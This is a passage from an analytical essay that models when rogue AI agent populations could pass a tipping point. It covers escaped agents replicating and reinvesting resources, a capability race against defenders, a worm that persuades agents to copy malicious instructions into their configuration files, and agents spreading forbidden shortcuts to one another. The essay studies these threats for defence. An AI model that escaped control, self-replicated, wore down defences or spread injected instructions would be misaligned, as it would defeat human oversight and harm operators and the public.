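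This sensitivity makes N_crit hard to estimate. If a laboratory ran 100 trials with 16 agents and saw ten successes, the estimated success rate would have a standard error of three percentage points. A true rate of 7% would put N_crit near 1,180, and a rate of 13% would put it near 176. β is even harder to estimate. Going from 16 agents to 32 should raise the success rate from 10% to about 12.2%, and a laboratory would need roughly 1,700 trials at each size for that difference to reach two standard errors.

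The derivation also drops a term that matters only for shallow trees. For a binary tree with a reference depth of three levels, Crawley and Tanaka's exact formula gives about 527 instead of 463. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in β.

### If coordination gets harder

The total work agents do may grow more slowly than their number, because they repeat each other's searches or spend time on messages. Crawley and Tanaka try three alternatives, keeping the rest of the example unchanged in each.

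If work grows as N^α, the formula for success has the same form, with αβ in place of β. For α = 0.72, the critical size rises to about 1,714. Nobody would have to measure α separately, because a β fitted to actual success rates already includes it.

A shared channel or a single controller could instead put a ceiling on useful work. Crawley and Tanaka model this as

C(N) = C_max(1 − e^(−N/N₀)),

where N₀, the scale at which work starts to level off, is 1,500 units. The critical size is then about 550. The ceiling on work also caps the success rate, at about 23% in this example however many agents join. If β is below about 0.0259, the cap is under 20% and every population shrinks. Defenders could get the same result by raising losses. In the main model, higher losses only push the critical size further out as long as μ stays below κ, but here a loss rate of 24% per interval would rule out growth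 at every size.

In the third variant, extra agents eventually get in each other's way:

C(N) = aNe^(−N/N₀),

where a is a constant. Work peaks at 1,500 units and then falls. The success rate passes 20% on the way up, at about 761 units, and again on the way down, at about 2,610, so the population grows only between these sizes.

This replaces the runaway branch with a high equilibrium. A population of 2,000 grows because its joint attempts succeed slightly more than 20% of the time. Above 2,610, congestion pushes the success rate below 20%, so losses exceed gains and the population shrinks. Any population that starts above 761 therefore settles at 2,610, while smaller ones die out. Both outcomes are stable equilibria, so the model is bistable in the strict sense. *Backward bifurcations and strong Allee effects in matrix models* finds the same combination in animal populations, where individuals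 help each other at low densities and hinder each other at high ones.

The high equilibrium is fragile in this example. Even at its best, the group succeeds only about 20.5% of the time. If β fell by about 5%, to 0.0332, the two crossings would meet at 1,500 units and disappear, and every population would shrink.

Crawley and Tanaka point out that congestion also has to be unavoidable. If surplus agents could sit idle or form separate teams, work would level off instead of falling, and the runaway branch would return. Capable agents that noticed their team was too large would presumably try to split it, so the bottleneck seems more plausible than congestion.

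### What one success is worth

The model's results depend heavily on a less obvious assumption, that one successful joint attempt adds κN units to a group of N. With κ = 1, a group of 16 gains 16 units and a group of 463 gains 463. Crawley and Tanaka justify this with the idea of a shared gate, meaning that once the group finds a way in, every member can use it to set up new agents in parallel. A flaw in widely used software might work like this, but a single stolen password for an account with a spending limit would not.

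Suppose instead that a success brings 16 new units regardless of group size. A group of 463 units with a 20% chance of success would then gain about three units per interval on average and lose 93. With β = 0.035, gains per unit fall with size once p is above about 3.4%, because p rises much more slowly than N. In the example, no population of 16 or more would grow. The critical size therefore depends on whether larger groups gain more from each success, as well as on whether they succeed more often.

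This may matter even if agents don't cooperate during the search. Suppose each agent tries separately, with a 1% chance of finding a way in, and any agent that finds one tells the rest. If their chances were independent, 23 agents would have a better than 20% chance of at least one success. Copies of the same model probably fail at many of the same things, so the real chance would rise more slowly with the number of agents, but a group of copies could still have a critical size if all of them used what one found.

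The shared gate also makes luck matter more than it does in the equation. In a large population, the results of many small independent attempts average out, but here the whole population succeeds or fails together. At the critical size, with κ = 1 and μ = 0.2, the population either grows by 80% in an interval or shrinks by 20%. It has a one-in-five chance of growing, so on average its size stays the same. But if it succeeds in exactly two intervals out of ten, it ends at 1.8² × 0.8⁸, or about 54% of its original size. The average stays level only because a few lucky populations grow very large.

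For a typical population to maintain its size, the success rate must be about 27.5% instead of 20%, and the formula reaches that rate only at about 7,800 units. This isn't a second sharp threshold, because a population of 300 that succeeded three times in a row would pass 1,700, and one of several thousand could shrink away after a long run of failures. The figure of 463 describes the average well only if the population makes many separate joint attempts or gains its new units gradually.

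### Constant losses, unlimited resources and identical units

Crawley and Tanaka suggest letting μ vary with size, since larger populations may be easier to detect. Under the power law, even a small rise in μ would offset the gain from size. Doubling the population from 16 units raises the success rate by only about 2.2 percentage points, and each later doubling adds less. With κ = 1, if every doubling also raised losses by 2.2 points or more, no population of 16 or above would grow.

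If defenders have a fixed capacity, losses per unit fall instead as the population grows, and the two mechanisms reinforce each other. Suppose friction removes 10% of units a week and defenders remove up to 50 units a week, reaching half that rate when the population is 500. Very small populations still lose 20% a week, as in the original example, but the critical size falls from 463 to about 180. At that size, joint attempts add about 31 units a week, while friction removes 18 and defenders remove 13. Estimating only one of the mechanisms would understate the danger the population poses.

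Scarcity has a similar effect. Suppose κ falls linearly from 1 when all resources are available to 0 when none are left. If there is room for 100,000 units, the critical size is still about 480, but growth stops at a stable equilibrium of about 36,000. If there is room for only 10,000, no population grows at all, even though that is more than twenty times the original critical size. The success rate rises so slowly with population size that mild scarcity cancels the benefit of a larger population.

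Crawley and Tanaka allow the units to differ but hold the mix of models, tools and budgets constant as the population grows. Real growth could easily change that mix. Agents that escaped from a laboratory might run a frontier model at first and then add units that run weaker public models on hijacked computers. Average capability would fall as N rose, so the population might never reach a critical size calculated from the original agents.

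N counts agents that work on the same attempt, so 1,000 agents in ten groups that cannot communicate are ten populations of 100. In the example, each of these shrinks by about 4% per interval, while a single group of 1,000 grows by about 2%. According to the review *The spread of non‐native species*, biological invasions can slow in the same way, since individuals that travel far ahead of the main population may be too few to establish themselves, even in suitable surroundings.

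### A small inflow

The low equilibrium is zero only because the model has no inflow. Suppose there is one, and new arrivals join the collaboration at once. With τ = 1 week, κ = 1 and μ = 0.2, the example becomes:

| Inflow per week | Low equilibrium | Critical size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 463 |
| 2 | 22 | 385 |
| 4 | 77 | 278 |
| 5 | None | None |

Without inflow, the population's net loss peaks at about 4.9 units a week, when there are about 167 units. Smaller populations have fewer units to lose, and larger ones replace more of their losses. An inflow above 4.9 units a week therefore exceeds the net loss at every size, so even a population that starts at zero eventually runs away.

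So a laboratory that kept every group of agents far below 463 would not necessarily be safe. Five escapes a week would be enough if the agents could find each other and cooperate. If they stayed apart, the population would settle at a low level, as it does in the independent model when agents are not capable enough to grow alone.

### Evidence that collaboration can stop helping

The best-known evidence that adding agents doesn't steadily improve performance comes from ordinary tasks rather than attempts to add agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, and found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. When a single agent already does well, a team has less room to improve on it, but its members still have to coordinate.

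The results varied greatly with the task. On financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations separately, teams with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Adding a rogue unit involves both kinds of work. Agents can divide up the search for vulnerable computers, but the steps from breaking into one to having a working new agent must happen in order. If most attempts fail at those later steps, β could be close to zero or negative.

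Kim and colleagues also varied team size from one to nine agents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, performance peaked at seven agents and then fell, which resembles the congestion variant. Across their experiments, the number of reasoning turns roughly tripled when the number of agents doubled.

They gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget, however, so each member of a larger team had less. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, every new unit brings its own computing power. *Agensh* (2026) is closer to that case. It describes a system in which agents choose their own subtasks and share their findings without a central controller. With a limit of six hours, going from one agent to 128 raised the average share of software tests passed from 19% to 29% on five hard programming tasks. On one task, 1,024 agents reached 55%, against 34% for a single agent. Treated as success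 probabilities, these shares imply a β of about 0.026 for the five-task average and 0.056 for the one task. Adding agents can therefore still help far beyond nine agents, but the gains come slowly.

The 45% figure is uncertain. Kim and colleagues calculated it from two terms in a statistical model. The first, the general effect of adding agents, was not distinguishable from zero. The second, the decline in that effect as single agents improve, was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for having only six benchmarks. Still, the threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of 16 further comparisons. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version Kim, Gu and colleagues published in 2026, describes the threshold as a practical selection rule and not a universal principle.

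Weak agents don't always benefit from a team either. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) found that, on customer-service tasks with the simulated user held fixed, a single agent was the better choice at every level of capability. The user supplied information turn by turn, so the agents could not divide the work in advance. The team's planner also couldn't see the details of the tools another agent had to use, so a better-designed team might have done better.

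Some apparent benefits of teamwork come from making more attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examined nine studies and found 123 paired comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt by one agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts and combine the answers. This is a good reason to doubt that communication helps, but it is less reassuring about rogue populations, because a larger population can make more attempts whether or not its members communicate. If one agent's success opens a gate for all of them, repeated attempts are enough to make p rise with N.

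Agents must still be willing to share what they find. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* gave eight models a task in which they lost nothing by helping each other, and told them to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%, and several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Small incentives to share largely fixed this. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, newer agents shared discoveries about vulnerabilities without being told to, so reluctance to cooperate is a weak reason to assume that β is small.

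Even if the 45% rule holds for attempts to add agents, it wouldn't rule out a critical size in Crawley and Tanaka's example. Their formula implies that a lone agent would succeed less than 1% of the time, and growth requires only a 20% success rate, so the population could cross its threshold while collaboration still helped. The rule would matter more in a harsher environment. If growth required a 60% success rate and a lone agent managed 50%, extra agents might not improve that rate, and the population would then shrink at every size.

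## When resources buy more capability

A rogue population can also spend what it gains on making each agent more capable. It might rent more computing power so that agents can work on a problem for longer, pay for access to a stronger model, or train its own model further. Better agents then earn or steal more, which pays for the next improvement. In the collaboration model, by contrast, agents achieve more together but each one stays as capable as before. Reinvestment can create a tipping point in the population's wealth rather than its size, even if a single agent holds all of it.

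### The critical stock

Let K stand for the population's stock of resources, meaning its money, computing power and usable accounts, valued in thousands of dollars. If the population reinvests everything it gains,

dK/dt = aK^(1+φ) − δK.

Each month the population loses a fraction δ of its stock to running costs, expired access and seizures by defenders. Each unit of stock brings in aK^φ a month, so a is the monthly return when K = 1, and φ sets how fast the return rises as the stock grows. If φ is zero, the return is constant and the stock grows or shrinks exponentially, like a population of agents that act alone. If φ is above zero, returns are increasing, and doubling the stock multiplies the return on each dollar by 2^φ, or about 1.41 when φ = 0.5.

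The stock grows if the return aK^φ exceeds the loss δ. The two are equal at the critical stock,

K* = (δ/a)^(1/φ).

Suppose, again for illustration, that φ = 0.5, δ = 0.1 per month and a = 0.01. Then K* = 10² = 100, or $100,000. A population with less than this loses more than it earns, becomes less capable and earns still less, while one with more than this earns more than it loses, becomes more capable and earns still more. This is a strong Allee effect in resources.

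The equation has an exact solution. Writing u = K^(−φ) turns it into the linear equation du/dt = φδu − φa, which gives

K(t)^(−φ) = K*^(−φ) + [K₀^(−φ) − K*^(−φ)]e^(φδt),

where K₀ is the starting stock. If K₀ is above K*, the square bracket is negative, so the right-hand side falls to zero at a definite time. K is then infinite. This blow-up time is

−ln[1 − (K*/K₀)^φ]/(φδ).

Here are two populations on either side of the threshold:

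| Month | Start at 81 | Start at 121 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 121 |
| 12 | 69 | 144 |
| 24 | 53 | 205 |
| 36 | 36 | 494 |
| 45 | 24 | about 5,300 |
| 47 | 21 | about 46,000 |
| 48 | 20 | infinite |

The richer population takes three years to quadruple its stock and then increases it more than ninetyfold over the next eleven months. A population starting at 400 would reach infinity after about 14 months, and one starting at 101 would take about 106 months.

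The critical stock is proportional to δ^(1/φ), which is the square of δ in this example. Raising monthly losses from 10% to 12% therefore raises it from 100 to 144, and the population that started at 121 would shrink. Outside income lowers the critical stock, as inflow did in the earlier models. If a human accomplice sent more than about $1,500 a month, even a population that started with nothing would eventually reach runaway growth.

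The height of the threshold depends mostly on φ. At K = 1, the return is a tenth of the losses, so it has to rise tenfold before the population can grow. That takes 100 times as much stock if φ = 0.5 and 100,000 times as much if φ = 0.2. Any positive φ gives a threshold in the model, but if φ is small, rogue populations may never get near it.

### How strong increasing returns might be

Nobody has measured φ for a rogue AI population, and the best measurements of increasing returns come from other fields. *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007) derives the same growth equation for city populations. It assumes that a city spends its resources on maintaining its residents and adding new ones, and that these resources grow as a power of its population.

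Data from US cities show mildly increasing returns for wealth and invention. New patents rose roughly as the 1.27th power of population and total wages as the 1.12th power, which correspond to φ = 0.27 and φ = 0.12. If rogue agents had returns like these, a tenfold rise in the return on each dollar would require a stock about 5,000 times larger at φ = 0.27 and over 200 million times larger at φ = 0.12. Rogue agents are very different from cities, so these figures are weak evidence about their actual φ, but they show that the threshold can be very far away even when increasing returns are clearly measurable.

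Comparing large and small cities can also give the wrong exponent for a single city as it grows. *Scaling trajectories of cities*, a study of Sweden, found that wages rose with population much more steeply within a city over time than between cities. It also found that the increasing returns were not robust in labour markets with fewer than 75,000 people. Comparing rich and poor groups of rogue agents at one moment could likewise give the wrong exponent for a single group as it grows, and the relationship might be least reliable at small sizes, where the critical stock is likely to be.

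Models of research make it possible to split φ into parts. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a version of the economist Charles Jones's 1995 growth model in which AI systems do the research:

dA/dt = cL^λA^(1−ω), with L = CA.

Here A is the computing efficiency of AI, L is the amount of AI research labour, C is the computing power available for research and c is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent ω is above zero because ideas get harder to find. If C stays constant, substituting for L makes dA/dt proportional to A^(1+λ−ω), so φ = λ − ω. Returns are increasing only if extra AI labour speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down.

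This version covers only efficiency, but a rogue population could also buy computers or pay for a better model. Once it runs the best model it can get, it can spend more money on longer runs and more copies, but it can't get a stronger model unless it can train one.

### Why the stock cannot become infinite

The equation reaches infinity because every gain immediately starts to produce further gains. In reality, somebody or something has to spend the money, set up the computers and train or install the improved model before the next round begins. Ord calls the time one round takes the generation time.

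Suppose the population earns and reinvests once a month instead of continuously:

K(next month) = K + 0.01K^1.5 − 0.1K.

The critical stock is still 100. A population that starts at 121 now reaches about 3,900 after 48 months, when the continuous equation gives infinity, and about 580,000 after 54 months. Growth is still faster than exponential, but the stock is finite in every month because a finite number of finite additions can't produce an infinite total.

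For the stock to become infinite, the cycles would have to shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. If the first cycle lasts one month and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two months. If the cycles last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 months and so on, they don't fit into any finite period, because that sum grows without limit. Ord shows that once the cycles shorten fast enough, the gain per cycle hardly matters, since even a constant gain would make the stock infinite.

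He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and developing new chipmaking technology can take decades. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* likewise finds the shortest delays in software improvement and the longest in chip production, which requires new factories. If cycles reach a minimum length and each adds a fixed percentage, growth becomes exponential.

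Resources are also limited. Bettencourt and colleagues point out that this keeps cities from ever reaching the infinity in their equation, and that a growing city needs major innovations at an ever faster rate to avoid stagnation or collapse. The 48 months in the example are therefore an upper limit on how long the equation can describe a rogue population, not a forecast of when that population would become all-powerful.

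### Friction that outgrows the gains

Some losses grow faster than the stock itself. A larger operation might need more coordination between its parts, or attract more attention per dollar. Adding such a loss gives

dK/dt = aK^(1+φ) − δK − bK^(1+ψ),

where b and ψ are positive. Growth per unit of stock is now aK^φ − δ − bK^ψ, and the long-run outcome depends on which exponent is larger.

If ψ is smaller than φ, the gains eventually outgrow the friction, however large b is, so friction raises the threshold but can't remove it. With ψ = 0.25 and the other values as before, the critical stock rises from 100 to about 188 when b = 0.01, and to about 14,200 when b = 0.1. If ψ equals φ, friction subtracts b from a, and no population grows if b is at least as large as a.

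If ψ is larger than φ, friction wins at large sizes and any runaway must end at a plateau. Take ψ = 1 and b = 0.0001. Setting growth per unit to zero and writing x for the square root of K gives

x² − 100x + 1,000 = 0.

The solutions are about 11.3 and 88.7, so the critical stock is about 127 and the plateau about 7,870. The population that started at 121 now shrinks, while one that starts at 130 grows to about sixty times its original wealth before it levels off, so the model is bistable in the strict sense.

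As b rises, the threshold and the plateau move closer together until they meet at K = 400 when b = 0.00025. At any higher b, losses exceed gains at every size, so no population grows. Defenders could therefore eliminate the tipping point by raising b above 0.00025. With b = 0.0001, raising δ above 25% a month would also eliminate it. Without the extra friction, a higher δ only raises the threshold.

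Friction can produce a plateau so high that something else would almost certainly stop the runaway growth first. With ψ = 0.6 and b = 0.001, for example, the threshold is about 143 and the plateau is about ten billion, or $10 trillion.

It would also be hard to tell from early growth which exponent is larger. Suppose one population has the friction just described and another has friction with ψ = 0.4, scaled so that both lose the same amount at K = 200. At K = 400, the first grows by about 6.4% a month and the second by about 6.8%. The first has a plateau and the second does not, but a few months of noisy data could hardly distinguish them. Ord argues more generally that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve.

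### When defences change too

A single critical stock exists only while defences stay the same. If defences improve, or if attackers wear them down, the model has to track both the stock and the strength of the defences, and the threshold becomes a curve.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by two authors at the US Federal Reserve, prove a theorem about such a "capability race". Their subject is attackers who use AI against the financial system. The same equations could describe a rogue population if A stands for its capability and P for the amount of prevention that defenders have built up, for example by revoking credentials and removing dangerous tools:

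dA/dt = A(re^(−θP) − δ)

dP/dt = w − ξA.

Without prevention, capability would grow at rate r and decay at rate δ. Prevention, P, multiplies the growth rate by e^(−θP), so θ measures how effective each unit of prevention is. Defenders add prevention at a constant rate w, while each unit of capability opens up new dangerous options at rate ξ, which reduces P. The theorem assumes that r is greater than δ and P can't fall below zero.

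The tipping point arises because more capability weakens prevention, and weaker prevention lets capability grow faster. Neither equation has a tipping point in capability by itself. If P stayed constant, capability would grow or decay exponentially from any starting level.

Both rates of change are zero when A = w/ξ and P = ln(r/δ)/θ. Nagaraj and Lee approximate the equations near this equilibrium with linear ones, in which one component of a deviation shrinks at the rate √(θδw) and another grows at the same rate. The equilibrium is therefore a saddle, meaning that the system moves towards it from two exactly opposite directions and away from it otherwise. The paths that lead into it form a curve called a separatrix. On one side of this curve, prevention keeps growing and capability decays towards zero. On the other side, capability grows and prevention runs out in a finite time, after which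 capability grows exponentially at rate r − δ.

In their example, r = 0.5, δ = 0.1, θ = 1, w = 0.3 and ξ = 0.5, with no units attached. The saddle is at A = 0.6 and P = 1.61. The whole curve follows from the fact that

w ln A − ξA + (r/θ)e^(−θP) + δP

stays constant along every path until prevention runs out. On the separatrix, this quantity has the same value as at the saddle. Solving for P gives the prevention that defenders need at the start:

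| Starting capability | Prevention needed for containment |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | None |
| 0.3 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.61 |
| 1.0 | 2.76 |
| 2.0 | 5.98 |

The outcome depends on the starting level of prevention as well as the attackers' starting capability. Attackers who start at 0.3 win if prevention starts at 0.5, while attackers who start at 1.0 lose if prevention starts at 3.

The early trend in prevention can also mislead a defender about the outcome. In the first of these cases, prevention rises at the start, but too slowly to stop capability from growing past 0.6 and wearing prevention down. In the second, prevention falls at the start, but capability shrinks to a harmless level before prevention runs out.

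Nagaraj and Lee emphasise the ratio w/ξ, which sets the capability at the saddle. In the example, doubling w moves the saddle from 0.6 to 1.2 and reduces the prevention needed against a starting capability of 1.0 from 2.76 to about 1.2. Halving ξ moves the saddle in the same way, so limiting what a more capable attacker could newly reach can be as valuable as removing dangerous options twice as fast.

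In the theorem's equations, prevention lasts until attackers wear it down. This is reasonable for a tool that defenders have deleted for good, but companies also issue new credentials, install new software and forget old restrictions. Suppose prevention also decays by a fraction η per unit of time, so that dP/dt = w − ξA − ηP. With η = 0.1, the capability at the saddle falls from 0.6 to about 0.28. Once η exceeds about 0.19, the contained state disappears and only one outcome remains, because even defenders who face no attack can't maintain enough prevention to stop capability from growing.

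The theorem is also limited to partial measures, which sufficiently capable attackers can eventually overcome. Nagaraj and Lee treat the complete removal of a dangerous type of action separately, because no attacker, however capable, can take an action that is no longer available.

The paper describes its numbers as illustrative and names the growth rate of offensive AI capability as the most important unknown. Its model has one attacker and a defender who sticks to a fixed plan. It doesn't include coalitions of attackers, the discovery of entirely new kinds of dangerous action, or a defender whose own AI improves separately. The paper also doesn't solve the harder problem in which chance plays a part and each side keeps adjusting its strategy to the other's.

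A is also hard to measure because capability, unlike money, has no natural scale. Doubling K means doubling a number of dollars, but it is unclear what doubling A means. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks roughly linear in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, the same progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Fitting the capability-race equations to data would first require choosing a scale on which capability grows and erodes prevention as the equations assume.

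### Poverty traps and intelligence explosions

Economists studied this kind of threshold long before anyone applied it to AI. One example is the poverty trap, in which a country is too poor to make the investments that would make it richer. In 1978, A. K. Skiba analysed an economy whose output rises more than proportionally with capital at first and less than proportionally later, much like the model above with a plateau. He showed that the best plan may be to build up more capital if the economy starts above a critical level, but to consume what it has if it starts below that level.

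In 1990, Costas Azariadis and Allan Drazen proposed a related explanation for lasting differences between countries. In their theory, returns on investments such as education can rise sharply once a country's accumulated knowledge passes a critical level. Two countries with the same technology and preferences can then follow different paths because one started with more knowledge.

Skiba's economy can choose how much to invest, whereas the rogue population in the equation always reinvests everything and loses a fixed share of its stock each month. A population that could choose might be harder to contain. If it cut its losses from 10% to 8% a month without earning less, its critical stock would fall from 100 to 64, so a stock of 81 would grow instead of shrinking.

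In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Others later turned it into equations. In Ray Solomonoff's 1985 version, AI researchers keep doubling the speed of computers, and each doubling lets them finish the next one in half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In Michael Kremer's 1993 model of human history, population also reaches infinity in a finite time, because larger populations produce more ideas, which support larger populations.

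Ord takes dA/dt = kA^r as the standard equation in recent work on AI. It has no loss term, so it has no critical size. Growth is faster than exponential if r is above 1 and slower if r is below 1, whatever the starting level. Removing losses from the earlier example also removes its critical size. The population that started at 121 would reach infinity after about 18 months instead of 48, and the one that started at 81, which shrank when there were losses, would do so after about 22.

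This difference makes sense if A stands for knowledge. A company still knows how to train a model efficiently after it pays its electricity bill. But a rogue population can lose its servers and accounts at any time, so the model needs a loss term for resources even if it doesn't need one for knowledge.

That distinction is a problem for the simplest model, which ties capability entirely to the current stock. Suppose a population's stock grows to 400, the population uses that wealth to develop better agents, and defenders then reduce the stock to 81. In the original equation, its return falls from 20% a month to 9% and it keeps shrinking. But if the better agents survive and still earn 20%, the population grows again by about 10% a month. Defenders can rely on the critical stock of 100 only if a population that loses its resources also loses the capability it gained from them.

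### An equation borrowed from climate science

*A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping (2026)*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, applies tipping-point mathematics directly to the "AI singularity". Its central equation is

dX/dt = F − aX(1 − pX)(1 − qX).

In the preprint, the variable X, which originally stood for a change in temperature, stands for AI capability. F represents outside drivers such as computing power and investment, which grow steadily over time in the model. The constants a, p and q, which are separate from those in the models above, set the strength of the obstacles to progress and the levels at which feedback and saturation take over.

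If q is zero, the equation becomes F − aX + apX². This has the same form as the earlier population curve, 5 − 0.2N + 0.001N², with F as the inflow, so it has the same kind of fold. Once F passes the fold, X grows to infinity in a finite time. The preprint calls this single-fold tipping. In one of its examples, the fold comes at about time 270.

If q is positive but smaller than p, the equation also has a high equilibrium, which lies at 1/q when F is zero. The low state disappears at one fold as F rises, and the high state disappears at another as F falls. After the low state disappears, X rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches the high state. X stays finite however small q is. The preprint concludes that infinite growth comes from leaving out saturation and isn't necessary for tipping.

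That conclusion follows mathematically, but the choice of q determines it. The preprint doesn't derive its equation from how AI systems work or fit it to any data, and it says that X is not a calibrated measure of AI capability. It therefore gives no evidence that AI progress is approaching a fold or that a ceiling exists. Several features it lists as common to tipping and the AI singularity, such as a threshold followed by rapid acceleration, also appear in the increasing-returns model, so observing them wouldn't show that the preprint's equation is the right one.

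*A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* notes that when q is very small, growth can look like a runaway for a long time before saturation slows it. Early data could therefore fit both q = 0, which implies infinite growth, and a small positive q, which implies a ceiling. The comparison of friction exponents has the same problem.

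## Growth models with no tipping point

Several models of how rogue behaviour spreads among AI agents have only one long-run outcome for each set of conditions. The starting size of the rogue population affects how quickly it reaches that outcome but not what the outcome is. These models still have thresholds, and growth in them can be fast, but they have no mechanism that makes a population shrink when it is small and grow when it is larger.

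### Infection with recovery

The standard example is the SIS model from epidemiology, named after the sequence susceptible, infected, susceptible. People catch a disease, recover and can then catch it again. For AI agents, let M be the number that an attacker could take over and N the number already taken over:

dN/dt = βN(1 − N/M) − γN.

Each infected agent would infect β others per day if all the rest were susceptible, but only a fraction 1 − N/M still is. Infected agents recover at rate γ, either by themselves or because somebody cleans them up. Growth per infected agent is therefore

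β(1 − N/M) − γ,

which is highest when the infection is rare and falls steadily as it spreads. If β is below γ, growth is negative at every size and the infection dies out. If β is above γ, even a tiny infection grows on average, and it settles at the endemic level

N* = M(1 − γ/β).

With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, the endemic level is two-thirds of all agents, whether the infection starts with 1% of them or all of them. As the basic reproduction number, β/γ, rises past one, the endemic level rises smoothly from zero, reaching about 5% of agents at 1.05 and a third at 1.5. At a fold, by contrast, the population would leave its low equilibrium.

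### The AgentWorm projection

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied this model to OpenClaw, an open-source platform for AI agents with more than 40,000 active instances. They built a worm that persuades an agent to copy malicious instructions into its own configuration file. The agent reloads the instructions at every restart and passes them on to other agents in shared chats. In 2,250 trials on an isolated network, the full attack succeeded 63% of the time, ranging from 40% to 84% across five language models. In another 90 trials, no agent removed the instructions by itself over five restarts.

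For the projection, Zhang and colleagues assumed that each infected agent meets five others per cycle of interaction and that operators clean up 5% of infections per cycle. They also tried a cleanup rate of 50%. They converted these figures to continuous rates,

β = ln(1 + contacts × success rate) and γ = −ln(1 − cleanup rate),

and put them into the formula for the endemic level. The models with the lowest and highest success rates gave these results:

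| Language model | New infections per infected agent in the first cycle | β/γ with 5% cleanup | Endemic level with 5% cleanup | Endemic level with 50% cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.00 | 21 | 95% | 37% |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 4.20 | 32 | 97% | 58% |

The paper's charts label the figures of 2.00 and 4.20 as R₀, the usual symbol for the basic reproduction number, but the threshold depends on β/γ. If each infected agent met only one other agent per cycle, the average success rate would give 0.63 new infections per cycle. With 5% cleanup, the worm would still reach about 90% of agents, because an infected agent would have about 20 cycles to infect others. With 50% cleanup, it would die out.

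Zhang and colleagues' formula implies that frequent enough cleanup can stop the worm, although they conclude that cleanup frequency alone cannot prevent a widespread outbreak. With five contacts per cycle, the worm dies out if operators clean up more than 67% of infections per cycle with Kimi-K2.5, or more than 81% with Minimax-M2.5, though those rates may be impractical. In the experiments, a sandbox that discarded changes to the configuration file stopped the worm completely, which corresponds to setting β to zero.

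The cleanup rates are assumptions, and the model applies them equally to small and large outbreaks. At the endemic level for Kimi-K2.5, 5% cleanup means about 1,900 repairs per cycle. Suppose instead that operators could clear 75% of a very small outbreak per cycle, but could never make more than about 1,400 repairs per cycle, and reached half that number at 1,000 infected agents. With Kimi-K2.5, an outbreak of fewer than about 270 agents would then die out, and a larger one would spread to about 38,700. A limit on cleanup, which the AgentWorm projection lacks, can therefore create a tipping point, just as a limit on hospital treatment makes some epidemic models bistable.

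### Rogue behaviour that starts by accident

A population of agents could also go wrong without an attacker. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an agent working on a legitimate task occasionally finds a forbidden shortcut. Other agents that read its messages or files may adopt the shortcut and pass it on. Some agents later correct themselves, and operators isolate or reset others.

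Their model puts each agent session in one of four states: susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered. Recovery gives no lasting immunity. For identical agents, the basic reproduction number is

R₀ = λq/γ,

where λ is the rate at which a rogue session passes its work to others, q is the chance that a recipient continues the rogue behaviour, and γ is the rate of recovery or containment. If R₀ is below one, a single rogue session leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − R₀) rogue sessions, including itself. If R₀ is above one, a single session can set off an outbreak across much of the population.

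With constant rates, this model has one stable outcome. Wu and colleagues don't derive a long-run level, and they describe the widespread outbreak in their diagram as schematic, but a simpler version shows why there can be only one. Let x be the share of sessions that are rogue, p the rate at which clean sessions go rogue by themselves, and β = λq. Leaving out the exposed and recovered states, which doesn't change the number of equilibria,

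dx/dt = p(1 − x) + βx(1 − x) − γx.

The right-hand side is positive when no sessions are rogue and negative when all of them are. Its graph bends downwards throughout, so it crosses zero exactly once. With γ = 0.1 per hour and p = 0.0001, about 0.5% of sessions are rogue in the long run at R₀ = 0.8, five times as many as without contagion. At R₀ = 2, half are rogue. Rare accidents can therefore lead to widespread failure, as Wu and colleagues argue, even when there is no critical size.

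Their model treats each contact as a separate chance to adopt the behaviour. A second outcome would be possible if agents needed several exposures. Suppose new infections were proportional to x², because an agent had to see the behaviour from two others, and none arose by accident:

dx/dt = βx²(1 − x) − γx.

With β = 1 and γ = 0.05, the behaviour would die out if it started in fewer than about 5% of sessions and spread to about 95% if it started in more. If contacts multiplied as rogue agents built new channels, the effect could be similar.

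In experiments by Wu and colleagues, one exposure to unsafe work was often enough to lead an agent to act harmfully. They gave agents an unfinished piece of unsafe work in each of 20 scenarios and told them to continue. In the four model set-ups of their main comparison, agents carried out the harmful action in 40–95% of cases, compared with 0–5% on normal tasks. This makes it less likely that repeated exposure is strictly necessary, but the exposure was artificial, because a model with weakened safeguards had written the unsafe work and it was inserted as the agent's own history. The researchers did not measure how often agents would encounter such material, pass it on or recover, so R₀ remains unknown.

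### When more attackers make waiting better

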